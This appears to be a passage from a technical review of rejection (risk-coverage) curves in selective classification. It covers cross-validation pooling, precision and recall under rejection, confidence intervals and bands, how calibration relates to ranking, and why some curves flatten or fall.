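Suppose one cross-validation fold has a wrong answer with confidence 0.3 and a right one with 0.5, while another has a wrong answer with 0.6 and a right one with 0.8. Each fold's classifier ranks its own cases perfectly, so each fold's accuracy rises from 50% to 100% after one rejection. If the four cases are pooled and rejected in order of confidence, accuracy goes from 50% to 66.7%, back to 50%, and then to 100%, because the first fold's right answer is rejected before the second fold's wrong one. Forman and Scholz describe the same problem for other ranking measures in *Apples-to-Apples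 in Cross-Validation Studies*. They recommend computing the measure in each fold and averaging the results, unless the study is meant to penalise scores that aren't comparable across folds.

The effect can be large. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, tested classifiers on 917 images of cervical cells. In each fold they divided a network's logits by a different constant, called a temperature, to improve its calibration. With two classes this doesn't change the order within a fold, but it does change the order across folds. They summarised each risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better:

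| Classifier | Five folds pooled | Average of the five folds |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.0072 | 0.0045 |
| Ensemble of two networks | 0.0020 | 0.0022 |

The single network's area is 3.6 times the ensemble's in the pooled results, but only about twice the ensemble's in the average. The averages aren't very precise either, because the single network made 31 errors across the five folds, or about six per fold.

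Evaluators also need separate data for any choice they make after training. Gogulapati used 45,000 images to train a network, 2,000 to decide which version of it to keep, 2,000 to build the scores and 1,000 to choose thresholds, and drew the curves on another 10,000. Albzour and Lam held out 15% of each fold's training portion from the network's training and used it to fit the temperature. Results are likely to look too good if evaluators make these choices on the test data, as when Le Cun and colleagues tuned thresholds on their test digits. The chosen point may have done well partly by luck, as the sixth rejection may have in the ten-case example.

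### Precision and recall for rare classes

Accuracy can be high on unbalanced data even if the classifier does badly on the rare class. Two other measures concentrate on one class, called positive, such as malignant tumours. *Precision* is the share of positive predictions that are right, and *recall* is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, compute both on the accepted cases at each threshold $\theta$:

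$$\text{precision}_\theta = \frac{TP_\theta}{TP_\theta + FP_\theta}, \qquad \text{recall}_\theta = \frac{TP_\theta}{TP_\theta + FN_\theta},$$

where $TP_\theta$ counts the positives that the classifier found, $FP_\theta$ the negatives that it called positive, and $FN_\theta$ the positives that it called negative.

These curves can fall while the accuracy rises. Suppose a test has 100 tumours, 10 of them malignant, and the classifier is unsure about most of the malignant ones it finds:

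| | Found malignant | False alarms | Missed malignant | Correctly benign | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 6 | 4 | 4 | 86 | 92% | 60% | 60% |
| 20 rejected | 1 | 2 | 2 | 75 | 95% | 33% | 33% |

Rejection removed some errors, but it also removed nearly all the malignant tumours that the classifier had found. Most of the remaining cases are benign, and these are easy to classify.

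Fischer and Wollstadt observed this pattern on 147 adrenal tumours, 45 of them malignant. At high thresholds, accuracy rose while precision and recall declined. They averaged the curves over ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation, but each test fold held only about 15 tumours, four or five of them malignant. The repeats reused the same patients, so the high-rejection end of the curves is based on very few malignant tumours.

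Recall computed only on accepted cases leaves out rejected positives. This is reasonable if a doctor examines every rejected case. If nobody does, the system has found only one of the ten malignant tumours in the example, a recall of 10%. Precision is undefined when no accepted case is predicted positive. Forman and Scholz show that the usual workarounds bias averages over cross-validation folds. Replacing the undefined value with zero lowers the average, while skipping the fold raises it.

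### Sampling error

The test cases are a sample, and another sample would give a different curve. The uncertainty is usually greatest at high rejection rates, where few cases remain. In the ten-case example, the curve reaches 100% accuracy when four cases remain, all classified correctly. Even a classifier with a true accuracy of 39.8% on such cases would get all four right 2.5% of the time, since 0.398⁴ is about 0.025. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% interval for the true accuracy therefore runs from about 40% to 100%.

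Other methods give different intervals for the same four cases:

| Method | How it works | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy | 100% to 100% |
| Percentile bootstrap | redraws the cases many times, with repeats, and takes the middle 95% of the results | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap with pseudo-counts | first adds one right and one wrong answer | 50% to 100% |
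| Wilson | pulls the estimate towards 50%, as if by adding about four imaginary cases | 51% to 100% |
| Agresti–Coull | applies the Wald formula after adding two right and two wrong answers | 45% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | uses exact binomial probabilities | 40% to 100% |

When every case in the sample is correct, the Wald interval has zero width, and the ordinary bootstrap can't produce an error that isn't in the sample. Both methods fail at the end of a good rejection curve, where few cases remain and accuracy is near 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated samples of 10 to 250 cases, found these two methods the least accurate, and proposed the pseudo-count version as a fix. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports a simulation with three trials per task in which the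 Wald interval contained the true success rate 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time.

More cases narrow the confidence interval, but a plotted point doesn't show how many cases it is based on. Four right answers out of four, 40 out of 40 and 400 out of 400 all appear at 100%, although their exact lower confidence limits are 40%, 91% and 99%. For the 784 correct readings among 800 accepted envelopes, the Wilson interval is 96.8% to 98.8%.

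A simple formula gives a sense of the numbers needed. For a threshold fixed in advance that accepts $n$ cases, *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the chance that the measured selective risk is off by more than $\epsilon$:

$$P\big(|\hat R - R| > \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

This bound requires 738 accepted cases for the estimated risk to be within 5 percentage points of the true risk with 95% confidence. The bound is cautious because it holds for any true risk. Still, a test set of 1,000 cases has only 50 accepted cases at a rejection rate of 95%, which is too few for a precise estimate.

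All these calculations assume independent cases. Several images of one patient, or several texts by one author, contain less information than the same number from different people. Anglin found that intervals for such data must be adjusted for the smaller effective sample size.

### Bands around the whole curve

Each interval so far is *pointwise*, meaning that it has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy at its own rejection rate. The chance that all the intervals contain the true accuracy at once is lower. Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, in *ROC Confidence Bands*, studied this problem for ROC curves, which plot the share of positives a classifier finds against the share of negatives it wrongly flags as positive. They call it a mistake to join pointwise intervals into a band, because the band is generally too narrow.

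The recommended band around the curve is based on the bootstrap. The evaluator draws 1,000 new samples from the test cases, with repeats, and makes a curve from each. The evaluator then measures the greatest distance between each new curve and the original, and finds the distance that 95% of the new curves stay within. The band extends that distance on either side of the original curve. In simulations with known true curves, such bands contained the true curve about as often as their stated confidence level in most settings, but did worse on very small samples.

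This procedure needs one change for a rejection curve, because the curve's right end varies so much that the greatest distance would nearly always occur there, making a band of constant width needlessly wide on the left. The evaluator can divide each distance by the standard error at that rejection rate, or end the band where too few cases remain. Sorting each new sample afresh also accounts for differences between samples in the threshold for a 60% rejection rate.

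Such a band is meant to contain the true curve. A curve from a new test set may fall outside it because that set has its own sampling error, so Macskassy and colleagues widen the band by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ to cover future curves from samples of the same size.

Neighbouring points are also strongly correlated because they share most of their cases. If errors were equally likely at every score, the correlation between the accuracies of the top $m$ and top $n$ cases would be $\sqrt{m/n}$ for $m$ smaller than $n$. For 780 and 800 accepted envelopes, it would be 0.99. A classifier's curve may therefore stay above another classifier's curve for a long stretch because of only a few lucky cases.

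The most confident case counts towards every point on the curve. If the tenth case in the example had been wrong, the curve would have started at 60%, reached only 75% after six rejections, and ended at 0%.

Two scores tested on the same cases share much of their sampling error, so comparing their separate bands can hide a real difference. A *paired* bootstrap evaluates both scores on the same redrawn cases and records the difference each time. Gogulapati did this with 2,000 redraws of the 10,000 test images and found entropy and maximum softmax probability indistinguishable in ranking quality. A score based on how far an image's internal features lay from those typical of its predicted class was 10 percentage points worse, with an interval from 9 to 11. These intervals reflect only the choice of test images. Gogulapati trained the network once, and the bootstrap doesn't measure how much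 another training run could change the results.

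## What a rising curve shows, and what it leaves open about calibration

In 1995, Dietterich and Bakiri claimed that a smoothly rising rejection curve shows that a score "can be transformed into an accurate probability measure". A top-two margin of 0.93, for example, isn't a probability, but some formula might turn margins into probabilities. Whether the curve proves that such a formula exists depends on what the curve's slope measures.

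### The slope

Let $A(r)$ be the selective accuracy at rejection rate $r$. Let $a(r)$ be the *local accuracy* there, the share of correct predictions among the cases next in line for rejection. The correct accepted answers, as a share of all cases, are the sum of the local accuracies above the threshold:

$$(1-r)\,A(r) = \int_r^1 a(s)\,ds.$$

Differentiating both sides gives $(1-r)A'(r) - A(r) = -a(r)$, so

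$$A'(r) = \frac{A(r) - a(r)}{1-r}.$$

The curve rises exactly where the classifier is less accurate on the cases being rejected than on those it keeps. In the postal example, selective accuracy is 98% at a rejection rate of 20%. If the machine correctly reads 90% of the envelopes at the threshold, the slope is (0.98 − 0.90)/0.80 = 0.1, so rejecting another 1% of the mail raises selective accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. The curve is flat if the machine correctly reads 98% of the envelopes at the threshold, and falls if it correctly reads 99%.

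The denominator makes the right side of the curve steeper. The same difference between $A$ and $a$ produces four times the slope at 80% rejection as at 20%, so a steep rise at the right end isn't by itself evidence of better ranking.

On unlimited data, a calibrated score never gives a falling curve. Its local accuracy at the threshold equals the threshold, and every accepted case scores at least that high, so the average accuracy of the accepted cases can't be lower than the local accuracy at the threshold. The same argument works for any score whose local accuracy never decreases as the score rises. A fall too large to be sampling error shows that the scores are not calibrated, but a rise doesn't show that they are, because the slope compares the cases at the threshold only with the average of all cases above it.

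### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

Suppose a classifier gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and all its scores lie between 0.98 and 0.99. Every wrong answer scores below 0.983, and every correct answer scores above it. The rejection curve matches the oracle curve, reaching 100% accuracy at 30% rejection. But if the scores were accurate probabilities, we would expect at most 20 errors, and there are 300. Dietterich and Bakiri's claim holds here, since replacing scores below 0.983 with 0 and the others with 1 gives accurate probabilities.

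*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a milder case from practice. A text classifier's scores lay between 0.15 and 0.65 and differed from its accuracy by about 51 percentage points on average. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, spread the scores from 0 to 1 and reduced the difference to 4 points. According to the paper, this also smoothed the risk-coverage curve. Spreading the scores can't smooth the curve alone, because the curve plots risk against coverage, not against the threshold. But it makes a threshold easier to set, since a small change in the threshold no longer rejects a large share of the cases.

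The opposite case is the score of 0.94 given to all 1,000 envelopes. It is calibrated, but the curve is flat because the local accuracy always equals the average. This example also shows a weakness in the 1995 claim, since even random scores can become calibrated probabilities if someone replaces them all with 0.94. For the claim to mean much, the transformation has to preserve the order of the scores, so that higher confidence becomes higher probability.

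A rising curve doesn't guarantee this either. Suppose the cases fall into four equal bands of confidence, with local accuracies of 50%, 70%, 60% and 90%:

| Bands rejected | Selective accuracy | Accepted errors, as a share of all cases | Local accuracy of the next band |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.5% | 32.5% | 50% |
| first | 73.3% | 20% | 70% |
| first two | 75% | 12.5% | 60% |
| first three | 90% | 2.5% | 90% |

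The selective accuracy rises at every step, although the third band is less accurate than the second. Rejecting the second band still helps, because its 70% accuracy is below the 73.3% average of the three bands that remain after the first is rejected. No order-preserving transformation can give the second and third bands their correct probabilities. The best one gives both 65%, which is calibrated but hides the difference between them. Swapping the two bands would raise accuracy at 50% rejection from 75% to 80%.

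### Counting errors over all cases

The third column of the table, the generalized risk $G$, reveals the misplaced band:

$$G(r) = \int_r^1 \big(1-a(s)\big)\,ds, \qquad G'(r) = -\big(1-a(r)\big).$$

The steepness of the $G$ curve at any threshold is the error rate of the cases at that threshold. Each band contains 25% of the cases, and rejecting the bands in turn lowers $G$ by 12.5, 7.5, 10 and 2.5 percentage points. Dividing by 25 gives local error rates of 50%, 30%, 40% and 10%. If local accuracy rises with confidence, the curve keeps getting flatter. Here it gets steeper again in the third band.

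The same calculation works on published error counts. Gogulapati used logistic regression, a standard statistical model, to combine several confidence signals into an estimated probability of error. One version combined maximum softmax probability with entropy, and the other added the feature-distance score described earlier. The differences between their error counts on 10,000 test images give these local error rates:

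| Images, from most confident | Two signals | Three signals |
|---|---|---|
| First 50% | 0.16% | 0.68% |
| Next 20% | 1.75% | 3.85% |
| Next 10% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Next 10% | 18.3% | 11.5% |
| Last 10% | 42.6% | 42.2% |

Both columns rise steadily, so neither score has a misplaced band at this level of detail. But the three-signal score had 34 errors in its most confident half, compared with 8 for the two-signal score. It ranked the images worse even though its probabilities were, if anything, slightly better calibrated.

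Evaluators usually check calibration with a *reliability diagram*. They group the predictions by stated confidence, for example into ten bins of equal width, and plot each group's accuracy against its average confidence. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) summarises the distance from it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|,$$

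where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. Gogulapati's three-signal score had an ECE of 0.019, against 0.026 for the two-signal score, but Gogulapati warns that some bins held too few cases for this difference to mean much.

The heights in a reliability diagram are local accuracies, which the slope of $G$ also gives. The diagram also shows the stated confidence, which a curve built only from the order of the scores can't show, but it leaves out the order within each bin. With ten equal bins, the scores between 0.98 and 0.99 all fall into one bin with an accuracy of 70%, so the diagram doesn't show that they are perfectly ranked. The constant score of 0.94 appears as a single point on the diagonal.

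### Chow's relation between error and rejection

Chow's theory assumes that the true class probabilities are known, which makes them calibrated by definition. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, write the two rates as integrals. If $w$ is the highest class probability of a case, $f(w)$ is the density of $w$ and $t$ is the threshold, then

$$R(t) = \int_{w<t} f(w)\,dw, \qquad E(t) = \int_t^1 (1-w)\,f(w)\,dw,$$

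where $R$ is the rejection rate and $E$ is the error rate over all cases. Raising the threshold by a small amount $dt$ adds $f(t)\,dt$ to the rejections and removes $(1-t)f(t)\,dt$ from the errors. Therefore

$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -(1-t).$$

This is the slope of $G$ again, with the local accuracy equal to the threshold, so at a threshold of 0.9, rejecting another 100 cases removes about 10 errors.

In *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, a paper on quantum measurement, Combes and Ferrie (2015) use a special case of Chow's framework in which the penalty is 1 for an error and $\lambda$ for a rejection. The best rule then accepts an answer if its probability of being correct is at least $1-\lambda$. At that threshold the curve's slope is $-\lambda$, so one more rejection would reduce the penalty from errors by as much as it adds for rejecting.

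*On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* points out that the error rate can be calculated from the reject function, which gives the rejection rate at each threshold. This requires no labels, because calibrated scores give the expected number of errors. Comparing the curve implied by a trained classifier's scores with the curve measured on labelled cases therefore provides a check on its calibration. In the example, scores between 0.98 and 0.99 implied an error rate of at most 2%, but the measured rate was 30%.

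### Why recalibration rarely moves the curve

Recalibration can't change the rejection curve if it preserves the order of the scores and creates no ties. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves this by showing that any set of cases accepted at one threshold before recalibration is exactly the set accepted at some threshold afterwards. After recalibration, though, the threshold also indicates accuracy. In the paper, a calibrated threshold of 0.9 means an accuracy of about 90% on the accepted cases. More precisely, cases that score 0.9 are correct 90% of the time, and the accepted cases as a whole do at least that well.

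*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), a study of language models that decline to answer, notes that with two classes, temperature scaling always preserves the order of items by confidence. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested temperature scaling on language models that flag harmful content and found that it corrected their overconfidence but left their risk-coverage curves unchanged. Rejecting the half of the items with the lowest confidence scores lowered the error rate by 7.4 to 13.5 percentage points more than rejecting a random half. The size of this benefit depended on how well each model's confidence scores ranked its errors below its correct answers, not on its overall accuracy or its ECE.

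Recalibration can worsen the ECE without changing the ranking. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) studied networks that label every pixel of an image. For one of its methods, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.035 to 0.043, while a measure of how well the uncertainty scores ranked the pixels stayed at 0.722. The original scores were already nearly calibrated, so there was little to correct.

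With more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder cases. Rabanser and Papernot write the maximum softmax probability at temperature $T$ as

$$s_T = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/T}},$$

where $d_j$ is the gap between the highest logit and the logit of each other class $j$. With two classes, the sum has one term, so the case with the larger gap has the higher score at every temperature. With three classes, the sum has two terms, and they can change at different rates. This is why doubling the logits, which amounts to a temperature of 0.5, made cases P and Q swap places in the earlier comparison of scores.

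Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare because two cases have equal scores only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't quite follow, because a pair that has crossed stays in its new order until it crosses again. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs cross between a temperature of 1 and the one chosen. Their tests on CIFAR-100, described below, are better evidence. Temperature scaling barely changed the curve in those tests, although it had a strong effect on one network trained on the ImageNet photographs.

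Methods that create ties carry a different risk because they can erase the ranking. *Histogram binning* replaces every score in a bin with the bin's accuracy. With ten equal bins, the scores between 0.98 and 0.99 would all become 0.70, which would fix the calibration but flatten a perfect curve. Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), listed binning among the methods that often improve ranking. The later paper with Papernot reverses this advice, citing experiments by Le-Coz and colleagues. In those experiments, both binning and *vector scaling*, which adjusts each class's logit separately, consistently made ranking worse.

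*Isotonic regression* is less crude. *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2026) describes it as fitting a non-decreasing step function to scores and outcomes. In the four-band example, it would assign both middle bands 65%. Breaking this tie at random would raise the accuracy at 50% rejection from 75% to 77.5%. Such ties never lower accuracy on the data used for fitting, because the method merges neighbouring scores only where their order was wrong or made no difference. They can lower accuracy on new data, especially if the fitting set was small and chance determined which scores were merged.

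No function of the score alone can separate cases that have the same score. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), a language model's stated confidence took only two values, so its risk-coverage curve had two steps. A score built from the model's answers to sub-tasks took 228 values, and its curve was nearly continuous.

### Five sources of the gap to the oracle

If recalibration can't bring a curve much closer to the oracle curve, something else has to. In October 2025, Rabanser and Papernot listed five reasons for the selective-classification gap. Their upper bound on the gap at any coverage is the sum of five terms, one for each reason:

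| Term | Source of the gap | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Some accepted cases are ambiguous even for an ideal classifier | Repeated labels, training methods that tolerate wrong labels |
| Approximation error | The classifier is worse than the ideal one on the accepted cases | A larger network, or training to imitate one |
| Ranking error | The score accepts the wrong cases | Ensembles, scores that use the network's internal features |
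| Statistical noise | The test set is finite | More labelled data |
| Other | Training stopped short of the best solution, or the data have changed | Better training, adaptation to the new data |

The ranking error is the accuracy lost, at a given coverage, by accepting the cases with the highest scores instead of those with the highest true chance of being right. In the four-band example, suppose every case in a band has the same chance of being right. At 50% coverage, accepting the top two bands gives 75% accuracy. The best choice is the second and fourth bands, which gives 80%, so the ranking error is 5 percentage points. The oracle, which selects cases by their actual outcomes, reaches 100%. Reordering the bands cannot close the remaining 20-point gap.

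The bound is better for listing the sources of the gap than for dividing the gap among them, because its terms overlap. Bayes noise and approximation error, as the paper describes them in words, add up to the entire selective risk. In the example, this is 25 points, which is already the whole gap, and adding the ranking error brings the bound to 30. The paper's formula for the approximation error also doesn't match its description. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, the formula gives zero whenever the classifier answers 1, whether right or wrong.

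The experiments on individual sources are more informative. Rabanser and Papernot varied the noise in an artificial two-class problem, and more noise lowered the curve. They also tested Gemma 3, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice exam questions. Its average gap over all coverages was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. They sorted the questions by how much people and language models agreed on them, so the comparison mixes ambiguity with difficulty.

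### Four scores on CIFAR-100

Rabanser and Papernot compared four scores on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, to find out which methods improve the ranking. They used a small convolutional network, the larger ResNet-18 and the even larger WideResNet-50. The first score was the maximum softmax probability, and the second was the same score after temperature scaling. The third came from *self-adaptive training*, which relabels doubtful examples while the network learns. The fourth came from averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks.

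Rabanser's thesis gives the full results, averaged over five training runs. The gap is the area between the measured curve and the oracle curve, so a gap of 0.086 means the measured curve was on average 8.6 percentage points below the oracle curve. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Score | Small network: gap | Small network: ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | WideResNet-50: ECE |
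|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.086 | 0.142 | 0.033 | 0.052 | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 | 0.033 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

On the small network, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error and about 1% of the gap. The ensemble was less well calibrated than the temperature-scaled network but reduced the gap by 24%. On the two larger networks, the ensemble reduced the gap by 21% and 16%. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap less, by 6% to 15%.

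Rabanser and Papernot attribute these improvements to reordering. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Unlike temperature scaling, which leaves every answer unchanged, self-adaptive training and ensembles also change which answers are right, and the gap depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as its ranking. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge this difficulty for methods that change the training. Replacing the small network with ResNet-18 reduced the gap from 0.086 to 0.033, more than any of the scores did.

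Rabanser and Papernot also tested whether a ResNet-18's internal features contained information about its errors that was missing from the confidence scores. They trained a small second network to predict the errors from those features, using images that the ResNet-18 had not trained on. If the second network predicts errors better than the classifier's own confidence does, a better ranking must be possible. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew considerably during training for the plain and temperature-scaled scores, but stayed near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble. On CIFAR-10, which is easier and has ten classes, it stayed near zero for all four. On photographs of car models, the advantage was small only for the ensemble.

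The theory behind this experiment connects ranking to *multicalibration*, a stricter kind of calibration that requires the stated probabilities to be right within many groups of cases as well as overall. Giving every envelope a score of 0.94 is calibrated for the mail as a whole, but not for either kind of address if the machine reads 99% of typed addresses correctly and 80% of scrawled ones. Correcting the scores within each group would place typed envelopes above scrawled ones, and the flat curve would rise. Building on work by Gollakota and colleagues, Rabanser and Papernot argue that the ranking error must be small if no second network can predict the classifier's errors better than the classifier itself does. This holds only for the features and kinds of network that the evaluator has tried.

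## Flat and falling stretches, and their causes

A rejection curve is flat where the rejected answers are as accurate as the ones the system keeps, and it falls where the rejected answers are more accurate. The cause may be the scores, the test labels or chance. A flat stretch can also be harmless, because the curve stays at 100% once every accepted answer is right.

### Telling a real dip from noise

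To check a dip, the evaluator picks two rejection rates and compares the cases rejected between them (the window) with the cases still accepted at the higher rate. The curve is lower at the higher rate exactly when the classifier is more accurate on the window than on the cases still accepted. These two groups are easier to compare than two points on the curve because they share no cases.

Suppose accuracy falls from 97.5% to 96% as the rejection rate rises from 80% to 90%. The table gives the counts that would produce this drop in a small test set and a large one, with 95% Wilson intervals.

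| Test cases | Right in the window | Interval | Right above the window | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% | 96 of 100 | 90.2% to 98.4% |
| 10,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 98.2% to 99.5% | 960 of 1,000 | 94.6% to 97.0% |

In the small test, the two groups contain five errors in total. If each error were equally likely to fall in either group, at most one would fall in the window about 18% of the time, so the dip could easily be noise. Under the same assumption, a split at least as uneven as the large test's 10 to 40, in the same direction, would occur about once in 100,000 tries. This comparison is better than checking whether the intervals overlap, because they can overlap slightly even when the difference is real.

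The evaluator should choose the window before looking at the curve. Someone who tests 20 windows at the 5% level will find about one "significant" dip by chance, even if confidence has nothing to do with accuracy. An evaluator who picked the window after seeing the curve can test it on new cases.

No test can prove that a stretch is exactly flat, but an interval for the difference in accuracy between the groups shows how large a rise or fall is consistent with the data. In the small test, the window could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points less accurate than the cases above it to 9 points more accurate.

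### The 1995 experiment

Dietterich and Bakiri found both flat and falling stretches in the curves they published in 1995 for two tasks. In NETtalk, the pronunciation task mentioned earlier, the classifier gives each letter of an English word one of 54 speech sounds and one of 6 levels of stress. They trained on 1,000 words and tested on the 7,242 letters of another 1,000. In ISOLET, the classifier identifies spoken names of the 26 letters, with 6,238 training examples and 1,559 test examples.

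For each task they trained decision trees (with the C4.5 program) and neural networks, some with one output per class and others with error-correcting codes. They also trained single "multiclass" trees that choose among all the classes at once and, on NETtalk, classifiers with an older "distributed" code whose bits have phonetic meanings. They measured confidence by the codeword distance gap for the error-correcting codes and by the top-two margin for classifiers with a score for each class.

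| Task | Classifier | Rejection curve |
|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | Trees, one per class or distributed code | Rises fairly smoothly |
| NETtalk | Trees, error-correcting codes | Rises smoothly, above all other tree curves |
| NETtalk | Multiclass tree | Does not rise smoothly |
| NETtalk | Network, 61-bit code | Rises throughout and reaches 100% |
| NETtalk | Network, 159-bit code | Falls at high rejection rates |
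| ISOLET | Multiclass tree | Becomes flat and ends very early |
| ISOLET | Networks, one output per class or error-correcting code | Reach 100% with over half the cases still accepted |

Dietterich and Bakiri concluded that C4.5's probability estimates for multiclass trees could be improved, but they did not identify the fault. A likely cause is the way a tree produces its scores. A tree sorts each case into an end point, called a leaf, and normally gives all cases in a leaf the same probabilities. C4.5 keeps splitting the training examples until each leaf contains only one class, then prunes some of the splits. The NETtalk tree for speech sounds had 1,425 leaves for 7,229 training letters, or about five per leaf.

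A decision-tree leaf that contains just five letters, all of the same class, can look certain when it isn't. In the companion study *Why Error-Correcting Output Coding Works*, Kong and Dietterich mention earlier reports that C4.5 often makes its worst errors where it has few examples. Such leaves would put wrong answers among the highest scores and create large groups of ties, producing a flat curve that ends early. This explanation is less complete for ISOLET, because Dietterich and Bakiri softened the trees' cut-offs there, which breaks some ties. Error-correcting codes reduce the problem by adding up the outputs of many trees.

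The fall of the 159-bit curve is harder to explain. Dietterich and Bakiri had seen the same pattern in several cases. Very long codes were usually best at low rejection rates, but codes of about 60 to 80 bits did better at high rates. They wrote that they had "no explanation for this behavior".

They also gave no intervals. At a rejection rate of 99%, only about 72 of the NETtalk letters remain, so a single error lowers accuracy from 100% to 98.6%. Chance could therefore explain a dip at the very end of one curve, but it is a weaker explanation for a pattern that recurred in several cases.

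### Correlated bit errors

Later research suggests that one possible cause is bit classifiers tending to err on the same cases. A wrong answer gets a large codeword distance gap only if many bits lean towards the same wrong codeword. This becomes rarer as the code gets longer if the bit classifiers err independently. If they tend to err together, a longer code may just repeat the same mistake more often, making the wrong answer look very certain.

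Kong and Dietterich found that bit errors are not independent. Pairs of trees with similar tasks made more simultaneous errors, and on all eight data sets accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain code length. To test the effect of more correlated errors, they forced all 31 trees to use the same first four levels of splits on an artificial problem with six classes and a 31-bit code. The individual trees became more accurate, but the combined classifier became less accurate because more of the trees' errors coincided.

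The same study offers an answer to a question Dietterich and Bakiri asked: why are the errors independent enough for the codes to work? Each tree has to learn such a complicated boundary that no first split looks much better than the others. The choice of first split is nearly random, so the trees develop differently.

This explanation is specific to trees. A neural network can compute all the bits from one shared set of internal units, as in the design Dietterich and Bakiri describe. Masulli and Valentini (2004), in *An experimental analysis of the dependence among codeword bit errors*, compared such networks with sets of separately trained networks, one per bit, and found that the bit errors were significantly less dependent on one another in the separate networks. This fits the NETtalk results, where long codes gave a rising curve with separate trees and a falling one with a network.

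Kumoi and colleagues calculated how much correlated errors limit a longer code. For one family of codes with equally spaced codewords, the effective distance is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{d}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_c^2\, d/2},$$

where $d$ is the number of bits in which two codewords differ, $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the noise specific to each bit, and $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the noise attached to each class. Random codewords differ in about half their bits, or roughly 30 for a 61-bit code and 80 for a 159-bit code. With $\sigma_0^2 = 0.6$ and $\sigma_c^2 = 0.2$, the values behind the limit of 10 mentioned earlier, going from 30 to 80 bits raises the effective distance only from 8.3 to 9.3.

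The formula explains why long codes stop helping, but not why they would do worse. Kumoi and colleagues found one longer code whose error rate on 8 to 12 classes of CIFAR-100 was 0.2 percentage points higher than a shorter code's, even though its codewords were 2.5 to 4.5 times as far apart. When they repeated the comparison with known class probabilities, the longer code's smallest effective distance was 6% to 11% below the shorter code's. But their model predicted a loss about six times as large as the one they observed, and when they replaced its Gaussian noise with the errors they had measured, it predicted a gain.

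Correlated errors are therefore a plausible cause of the 1995 fall, but the later results don't establish this, because they concern bit errors and overall accuracy rather than how well the gap ranks the answers. A direct test would be to train a separate network for each of the 159 bits and redraw the curve.

The training hardware may also be a cause. Dietterich and Bakiri trained their NETtalk networks on special hardware with low-precision weights and a fixed learning rate, and the fixed rate had made an error-correcting code hard to train on another task. Uneven distances between codewords could also distort the gaps. Shuffling the codewords among the classes would test this. Dietterich and Bakiri shuffled them for trees with a 61-bit code, and accuracy stayed between 73.3% and 73.8%, but they reported no rejection curves for that test.

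### When the score doesn't suit the network

A poor confidence score can flatten the curve of a very accurate classifier. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023, revised 2024), Cattelan and Silva tested 84 networks trained on ImageNet. One accurate network, EfficientNet-V2-XL, never had an error rate below 5% when they used maximum softmax probability as the score. At low coverage, rejecting more images raised its error rate.

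Cattelan and Silva then changed only the score. They subtracted the mean $\mu$ from all the logits $z_k$, divided by a measure of their overall size, and took the highest result:

$$s = \max_k \frac{z_k - \mu}{\big(\sum_j |z_j - \mu|^p\big)^{1/p}}.$$

The number $p$ determines how much the largest logits dominate the denominator. With $p = 4$ and a mean near zero, a top logit of 10 gives a score of 1.00 if the others are all near zero, but 0.88 if the runner-up is 9. Cattelan and Silva used 5,000 images to choose $p$ and tested on the other 45,000, although fewer than 500 images were enough to get nearly the best result. With the new score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate at 55.3% coverage. Its answers had not changed, so the earlier 5% floor came entirely from how the old score ranked them.

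The next table compares this network with VGG16, which is older and less accurate. It gives normalised areas, where 0 is the oracle curve and 1 is random rejection.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| The same, with temperature chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same, with temperature chosen for the curve | 0.196 | 0.184 |
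| Softmax margin | 0.382 | 0.190 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
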